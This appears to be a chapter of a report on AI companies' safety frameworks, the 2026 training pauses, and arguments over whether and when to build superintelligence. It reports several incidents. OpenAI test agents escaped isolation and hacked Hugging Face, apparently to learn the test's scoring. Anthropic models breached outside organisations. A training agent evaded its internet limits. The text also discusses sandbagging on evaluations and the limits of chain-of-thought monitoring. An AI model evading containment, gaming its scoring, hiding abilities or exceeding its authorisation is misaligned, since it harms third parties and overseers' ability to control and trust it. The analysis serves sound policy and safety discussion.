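A company doesn't necessarily have to stop when its model crosses a threshold. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI rated a model again after adding safeguards. It could release the model if the new rating was Medium or lower, and continue developing it if the rating was High or lower. A model with Critical abilities could therefore still be released if OpenAI judged its own safeguards strong enough.

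People outside the companies have written codes too. In *The Singularity Principles* (2022), the British futurist David Wood asks developers to question whether a technology is desirable at all, spell out its effects on third parties and reject designs that nobody can understand. He wants development to halt if developers don't uphold these principles, but no company has to follow them. His code starts closer to the outsiders' interests than the company frameworks do, because the companies assume they will build the model if they can do so safely.

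### What changed after 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's central promise, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training AI once it reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. A board member defended the change, saying the company should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

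The image of Odysseus tied to the mast weakens the argument for flexibility. In the *Odyssey*, he has his crew tie him there because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A promise to pause binds a company in the same way, since the temptation to carry on will be greatest when its models are most valuable. Anthropic answers that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, which may be a good reason to drop the promise. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

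The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the policy change openly, but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on and so made future agreements harder. Some people probably did rely on them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. An engineer who turned down a job elsewhere because of Anthropic's pledge has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

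thezvi also gives the old policy credit for some real achievements. It led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, and gave California and New York an idea to put into law. It did not produce agreement on how dangerous any particular model was, especially in biology.

OpenAI also loosened its rules. In the April 2025 version of its framework, it stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main dangers and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

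| | First version, 2023 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if safeguards fall behind | Pauses training | Chooses a response and reports on the risk (2026) |
| OpenAI, before releasing a dangerous model | Safeguards must bring the risk down to Medium | Safeguards must make severe harm sufficiently unlikely (2025) |
| OpenAI, if a rival releases one without safeguards | No exception | May relax its own requirements (2025) |

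Anthropic also sets itself public goals with dates. One was to build a system by January 2027 that finds jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing the system's results with those of the paid outsiders from April to September. This work is useful, and a specific goal is easier to check than a general intention. But Anthropic sets the goals, decides whether it has met them and may change them, and it would not have to stop training if it missed one.

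### What the tests can show

A framework depends on its tests, and Häggström argued in August 2025 that these tests fail in three ways. He accepted that no released model had yet caused a society-wide disaster, but he thought this was mostly because models were still too weak to seriously challenge the tests.

His first criticism is that testers can never cover every situation a model will meet. People kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Even if a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people use it a billion times a day, that allows up to about 300,000 failures a day, and this figure rests on the generous assumption that the tests resemble real use.

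OpenAI would reply that it doesn't rely on tests alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a series of protections. Researchers keep a new model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They test its alignment before staff use it more widely and monitor it closely afterwards. OpenAI adds protections against misuse when it releases a model publicly. It has also long argued for releasing weaker models first, so that people can learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. This works well for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but it doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible, which is the case Häggström worries about.

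His second criticism is that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous, that the tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models sandbag, that chance rises to 5.8%. If all of them do, it is 10%, the same as without testing.

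OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the abilities it was looking into but did not yet test for. Häggström thought this came very close to admitting that the tests don't work. That is a little harsh, since the tests still catch dangerous models that don't sandbag. But he is right that they work worst on the most capable models, which matter most.

Developers try to catch deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, which may include a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, lists more of this monitoring among its new safeguards. Monitoring helps only while people can follow the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president,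 Greg Brockman, admit that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Häggström's third criticism is that testing is already a form of deployment. A company should rule out dangerous powers of manipulation before letting its staff interact with a model, but it can only do so by testing the model. Sandboxes and restricted access are supposed to solve this. The objection may have seemed theoretical until July 2026, when a test at OpenAI ended in an attack on another company.

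### Agents that left the test

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This also supports Häggström's second criticism, because a test score is not very reliable if the agents are targeting the scoring system.

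OpenAI failed in its duty of precaution. It had tried to isolate the agents, but the isolation didn't work, and the attack harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI also had a duty of disclosure. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably caused it. OpenAI did better later, when it gave METR enough information for an independent report and published its own technical account on the same day.

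Anthropic then disclosed breaches by its own models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found evidence of them after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. So Anthropic had failed at precaution too. It did tell the public without waiting for a victim to do so, but only after a competitor had made a similar admission. One company's openness may have prompted another to look through its own records, which is a good argument for requiring such announcements. (OpenAI's agents had also broken into the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the company had not yet noticed.)

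### Training pauses and the release of Astra

The duty of restraint came up in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had paused some of their work. Early that month OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, was Critical at hacking. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several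 weeks.

Some of these precautions require a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, safety slows developers down, and this figure gives some idea of how much. A competitor with the same computers and no such monitoring could do about 20% more work.

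OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This is roughly how a framework is meant to work. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it.

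But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that summer. It had good reason to, since the attack on Hugging Face had shown that some of its assumptions were wrong, and it said the new safeguards would be tougher. Still, a rule gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's pledge, which the company removed, had the same weakness.

Later in September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models while it worked on security. Altman and Brockman later said that these steps had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

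OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, holding back a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's November account of its safety work confirms the decision. This is the best example of restraint in the 2026 record, because the company saw its own test results and gave up a product it was almost ready to sell. It also shows that testing is useful despite Häggström's criticisms, since failing a test can be strong evidence that a model is unsafe, even though passing one is only weak evidence that it is safe.

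### Calls to slow everyone down

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so in 2026 some developers began asking for a slowdown that would bind their competitors too. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development.

Some critics thought this was self-serving. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, manton (2026) points out that a pause is convenient for a company already earning billions, because the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic was right to warn people but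 understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

A policy can help both Anthropic and everyone else, so the charge of self-interest doesn't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea, but it is a reason not to let Anthropic choose the terms.

In July a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* gave the campaign a name. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. He is much harder to accuse of marketing than his former employer is, though giving up money doesn't make his forecast correct.

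A few days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ball (2026) summarises his reasons in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because models then couldn't deceive anyone or act as coherent agents. He wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was now helping to build better AI across the industry and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

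He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one a company can take alone.

Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier AI development. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he then told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Häggström had demanded of Altman a year earlier. The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had nevertheless kept releasing advanced models.

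ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns. A general slowdown would add little if every company held back its own dangerous models. But relying on each company's restraint leaves outsiders unprotected from any company that doesn't hold back, which is the one they most need protection from.

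Zuckerberg proposes instead that AI companies should use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. This might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would limit only the share of computing power used for self-improvement, not the total amount. A company that cuts that share from 30% to 10% while tripling its total computing power still uses as much for self-improvement as before.

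On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help a company notice that it was breaking its own rules. But NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* describes the accord as voluntary, and a company with an auditor and a committee could still train new models as fast as its computers allowed.

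### Six weeks and fourteen days

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October roadmap, Anthropic treated the speed of research as a separate problem from the danger of any one model. This adds to the older frameworks because a company could pass every test on every model and still move too fast for anyone to understand the results.

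The company's critics weren't satisfied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

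On 30 November Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. The delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was too slow. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

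Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed down alone, at least for a few weeks. That weakens the claim that one company cannot hold back by itself, though it is weaker evidence on whether a company could do so for years.

Amodei also proposed five principles for a federal law. As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains, companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. A government agency or licensed independent organisation would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Embedded evaluators would check compliance. The last two principles are a speed limit on recursive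 self-improvement and a wider effort to pace the frontier. (Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and victims to keep their right to sue.)

The most novel part is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try out a 14-day version on itself. A fixed wait makes little difference while each generation takes many months, but it becomes very restrictive if AI starts building its successors quickly. Suppose training were instant and each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, as in the earlier example of an intelligence explosion.

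| Wait between generations | Most generations in a year | Intelligence after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 times the start |
| 60 days | 6 | 1.8 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.5 times |

The longer waits would turn an explosion into something that people might have time to examine. The 14-day version would do much less.

The six-week training delay also has exceptions. Tech Trenches notes that it doesn't apply to alignment, security and other safety work, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Safety work is often hard to distinguish from other work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research also continues during the delay.

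Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when it is ready to start. Its share prospectus had already disclosed in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new. The blog still believes that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates if Anthropic allowed it to publish them.

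Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, since funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day. But investors plainly didn't regard six weeks as a serious sacrifice. A better example of sacrifice may be the company's Mythos model, which, according to Tech Trenches, it held back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by doing so.

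thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's plan is good but too weak. The major developers already test their models, so a law that requires tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. A company could also write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. thezvi says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law and another that it really uses. Amodei's proposed regulator would answer part of this objection if it could actually refuse permission for a release.

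### Limits on how capable AI may become

Slowing down gives people more time but doesn't set a stopping point. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits that depend on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models, as Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports.

An Anthropic employee claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence division, then warned that superintelligence was arriving. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he argued AI could soon automate AI research, because it demands much less intelligence than that proof. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial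 Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He also called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

That is a striking statement from the head of a superintelligence division. It undermines the excuse that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. But Expansión notes that Wang did not specify what changes he wanted, and Meta is still competing to build superintelligence.

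Altman and Brockman were more specific on 30 November. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year.

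One proposal is to measure progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. An agreed number would be harder to argue about than a description of dangerous abilities, but it would miss some dangers, because a model can become much better at hacking through practice without predicting text any better. Developers would also need to calculate perplexity on the same text and in the same way for their figures to be comparable.

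Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. OpenAI also hasn't said what evidence would make it give up building superintelligence.

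## Whether to build superintelligence at all, and when, 2000 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, though the company is still working towards it. Some people think nobody should ever build it, whatever the safeguards. Others would wait until certain conditions are met, and still others would build it quickly but pause before using it. One can even argue that there is a duty to build it soon, because tens of millions of people die every year of things it might cure. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous superintelligence would be, but at least as much about whose lives count and how much is lost in a year of delay.

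### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robots more intelligent than people. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Joy thought small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. The products could also copy themselves, so one mistake might spread everywhere. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would give up developing the most dangerous technologies and even seeking some kinds of knowledge.

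Joy cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972. He wanted similar agreements, with inspections, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

He also doubted that success would be worth having, because people who merged with their machines to live longer might no longer be human. This doubt strengthens the case for never building superintelligence, because better safety research can't resolve it. Someone who thinks humans should run their own affairs has a reason to refuse even a safe machine that would run them better. An advocate of "never" can add that people would have to keep control forever. With only a 0.1% chance of losing it each year, they would have about a 63% chance of losing it within 1,000 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

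The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, replied that giving up whole fields of technology would lose enormous benefits, require something like a totalitarian state, and drive the work underground to less responsible people. He did accept giving up narrower technologies, such as machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Joy's own precedent, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, partly supports Kurzweil, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But a ban can be worth having even if somebody cheats. Training the most capable AI models also takes very large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a biological laboratory.

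The loss of benefits is harder to dismiss. Unlike giving up biological weapons, which deprives most people of nothing they want, never building superintelligence may mean giving up cures for most diseases.

### Why a total utilitarian would wait

A total utilitarian judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, counting possible future people as much as those alive today. It might seem that such a person should be in a great hurry to settle space. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that our local group of galaxy clusters contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, so every century of delay in settling it would mean roughly that many fewer lives.

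Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of a future that could last, say, a billion years, while extinction loses all of it.

- A delay of one year loses a billionth of it.
- A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction saves, on average, a hundredth of it.
- The cut is therefore worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

For a total utilitarian, even a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of catastrophe would justify waiting 1,000 years to build superintelligence. They should therefore care much more about whether it goes well than about when it arrives.

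This argument doesn't support never building superintelligence, since that could waste nearly everything Bostrom wants to save. Waiting is also dangerous. If nuclear war or an engineered plague had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a century's delay would add nearly 10 percentage points of risk. Many people also don't accept that a possible person's life counts as much as an actual person's.

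### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a heart patient having a dangerous operation than like playing Russian roulette, which other writers have compared it to. The patient might die during the operation, but he will die without it, and if it succeeds he gains many healthy years.

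His simplest comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and if medicine could keep everyone at that rate, the average person would live for another 1,400 years or so (1 ÷ 0.0007). Let *x* be the chance that the machine immediately kills everyone. Building it gives people more years on average if:

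1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom's argument supplies the best case for a duty to build superintelligence, though he doesn't claim that anyone has one. About 170,000 people die every day. A team that could prevent most of those deaths but chose to wait would be like a doctor who withheld medicine from dying patients. The old, the sick and the poor would suffer most from the delay, since they have the least time left or the worst lives now. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably shorten the best waiting time.

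### What a year of delay costs

People could delay building superintelligence rather than build it today or never, and safety research during the delay might make it less dangerous.

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. A 0.75% chance of killing everyone would also kill about 62 million people on average. Counting only lives, then, a year's wait pays if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. (The required cut is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because waiting costs nothing to people whom the machine would have killed anyway.)

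If safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, waiting another year is worthwhile only while the risk is above the level in the table.

| Cost of a year's delay | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the death rate in Bostrom's models | 72% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 0.75%, the real death rate | 43% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.1%, an invented yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

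At the real death rate, if superintelligence carries a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, it is worth delaying for ten years, when the risk will be about 7%. For the same case, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only eight months.

The difference comes mostly from Bostrom's simplified death rate. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, and to make the average remaining life 40 years he has to set that chance at one in 40, or 2.5%. In reality most people die old, so far fewer will die in the next few years than in his models. The best delay is probably somewhat under ten years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but eight months looks much too short.

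The bottom row is closer to how a total utilitarian would think. If new people replace those who die, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also noticed that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks. A team might therefore respond to better safety methods by starting sooner, which would reduce the benefit to everyone else.

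### Consent, future people and 1,400 years

A heart patient considering surgery decides only for himself, but a team that builds superintelligence would decide for eight billion people, including a healthy girl in Azerbaijan who may have 65 years left. Bostrom accepts that the young and comfortable should prefer a later date for superintelligence than the old and sick, but somebody still has to choose one date for all of them.

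The average also doesn't show who gains. Bostrom notes that his *x* can stand for the expected share of people killed. The simple comparison would therefore justify building a machine that was certain to kill 90 of every 100 people, as long as the other ten lived for 1,400 years, though few people would liken that to operating on a patient.

Häggström argued about this with a reader of his newsletter. The reader would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance that everyone could live well for 1,000 years, and would seriously consider accepting a 20% risk. Häggström doubted that ordinary people would think this way, and said they should at least be asked. He also thought it wishful to put the risk as low as 20%, let alone 1%, under present conditions. The reader liked the surgery comparison but conceded that one should generally postpone an operation until it is safe.

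Bostrom acknowledges that his models leave out everyone not yet born, and he calls his paper only part of the answer. Even if this omission does no wrong to people who never exist, it matters to people alive now. Most parents hope for grandchildren, and many people without children would be sorry if humanity ended. In reply to a related worry, Bostrom says that love for one's children favours waiting while love for one's parents favours hurrying, so the two may cancel. That reply doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, because extinction would frustrate that wish and delay would not.

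The 97% limit also depends heavily on how long people would live afterwards and how much they value the distant years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, using Bostrom's figures and formulas.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never building |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| Each extra year adds slightly less value than the one before | 93% |
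| People care 3% less about each year further into the future | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years, for 60 in all | 33% |

If nobody expected safety to improve, launching at once would be best under Bostrom's first model even at a 95% risk. With the 3% discount, launching would never be best at a risk of 50% or more. The strength of the surgery argument therefore depends on whether a person values her thousandth year as much as her next one. Still, all of these limits are far above the risks Compton and Aaronson said they would accept.

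In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position abhorrent under present circumstances, and he has said that the thought of policymakers reading *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives him nightmares. In the comments on the paper, another critic expected people to quote it loosely in favour of acceleration, despite its caveats. Bostrom answered that he was examining one element of a complicated question and wouldn't endorse it as his whole view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a company that wanted to hurry would find the surgery comparison much easier to quote than the caveats.

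### A pause near the end

Bostrom suggests that a team move quickly until it can build a superintelligent system, then pause before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom argues that safety research goes faster once researchers have the real system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work instead of studying weaker models and guessing which lessons will carry over. He supposes a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, about another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. If he is right, a year of waiting at that stage could improve safety as much as several years of waiting now, and the best pause would often last months or a few years.

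He is relatively favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is currently a few months, and moving "swiftly" encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that companies can pause briefly, but a team that had just built superintelligence would be under far more pressure to use it.

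The plan also assumes that people can keep the system contained while they study it. OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents during a hacking test in July 2026. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it passes three tests in a row about half the time. Real tests may catch dangerous systems even less often, because a system trying to escape might pass every test.

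Bostrom lists many ways in which an earlier or broader pause could backfire:

- Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move the work into military projects.
- Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended.
- A temporary pause might become permanent, with each year's decision-makers putting it off again, like a swimmer who keeps deciding not to enter the cold water just yet.
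- A state strong enough to enforce the pause might become oppressive.

These dangers are real, but some of them are more a reason to design a pause carefully than to reject one. A ban that covered military projects would avoid the first danger, for example. The second is the hardest for supporters of a long ban to answer, because cheaper computing might eventually let a small group do what now takes a huge data centre.

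Bostrom also argues that a much longer wait for a safer machine, even decades, would be justified if medicine found a way to slow ageing drastically without superintelligence. A government that wanted to be cautious and still find cures could therefore spend heavily on medical research, including research that uses less powerful AI.

### Would better minds be worth our extinction?

Some people would accept human extinction if humanity's successors were good enough. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, has argued that the goal should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future.

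The best argument for this view starts from total utilitarianism. If happiness is what matters, then happiness in a computer should count as much as happiness in a human brain. A machine mind might be happier than any human, last much longer and use far less energy, so a universe full of such minds could contain much more happiness than one full of people. Refusing to create them because they aren't human would then look like prejudice.

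Even someone who accepts all this has little reason to accept human extinction. Bostrom estimates that 10¹³ stars are within reach, so successors that left the Sun to humans would give up one ten-trillionth of their resources. Successors unwilling to do that hardly seem worthy. They might also feel nothing, since a machine can behave intelligently without being conscious, and humanity would then have died for a universe in which no one is conscious. Creating happier beings also doesn't cancel the claims of the eight billion people alive now.

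Another of Häggström's readers distinguishes between saying that AI should replace humanity and predicting that digital beings will dominate the future, but thinks the two differ little in practice. If digital minds ran the world, the reader argues, biological humans would lose any say in it and eventually disappear. That prediction is too hasty, because a powerful group can protect a weaker one, but it is a good reason to ask anyone who welcomes such a future what would protect the humans in it.

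### Reasons not to create such minds

The opposite view is that people have a duty not to create minds like these. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gathers several arguments for it. Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that we shouldn't build machines that we would owe anything to, because caring for them would take resources from people. Thomas Metzinger wanted a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that might create artificial consciousness, because such research could cause an explosion of suffering. David Benatar holds that bringing any sentient being into existence harms it.

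Metzinger's argument seems the most useful here. Anyone who has a conscious program can copy it, so a mistake that made one mind miserable could make a billion minds miserable within a week. This doesn't rule out building a superintelligence that feels nothing, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so a team couldn't show that its own system felt nothing. Most people won't accept Benatar's argument, since it also implies that they shouldn't have children.

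Klotz argues from evolution that general intelligence has a short and worrying record, although people assume it is extremely valuable. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The traits known to have helped animals survive mass extinctions include small bodies and varied diets, but not cleverness. Larger-brained mammals are more likely to be endangered, partly because they breed slowly. Humans alone have invented several ways to wipe themselves out. Klotz concludes that even a well-aligned AI could inherit this problem, because the power to change the world tends to exceed the ability to predict the results. He thinks the burden of proof should fall on the builders, but he doesn't ask for a ban.

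The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species, humans, against a group of related species. Mammals as a group have lasted more than 200 million years. Humans may also not be the only organisms to have endangered themselves. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz praises for lasting billions of years, filled the air with oxygen that poisoned much of the life then on Earth, and they may have helped to freeze the planet.

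Klotz acknowledges the best objection, that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. More importantly, people usually want superintelligence for medicine, wealth and knowledge, which survival records don't measure. His point about alignment is better than his evidence from fossils, because an AI that did exactly what people asked could still help them build something they couldn't control.

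### Not until two conditions hold

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would ban the development of superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Public opposition could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that a project was safe.

Miotti, who runs ControlAI, notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The conditions probably made this possible, since they let people who hope for superintelligence in 20 years sign the same sentence as people who hope it never comes. Researchers could use a slowdown to make superintelligence safer, so Miotti goes too far in arguing that slowing down does nothing about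 the danger of extinction because the machine still arrives. But a slowdown without conditions ends on schedule whether or not anyone has made it safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a ban, but not because they think superintelligence is bad in itself. Bostrom points out that their proposed treaty has no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence after some very long delay. Their position makes sense if the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

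The strongest case for waiting until conditions are met is the general case for precaution, which is that people can lift a ban if it proves mistaken, while extinction is permanent. The total utilitarian and the girl in Azerbaijan can both accept this argument, but the man with a fatal illness has much less reason to.

### The bills in Britain and the United States

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Miotti calls it the first of its kind in the world. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can get around, displace or disable the human authorities. Under the bill, the government would also monitor and restrict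 "precursors", the resources people could use to build such a system, and would seek an international ban.

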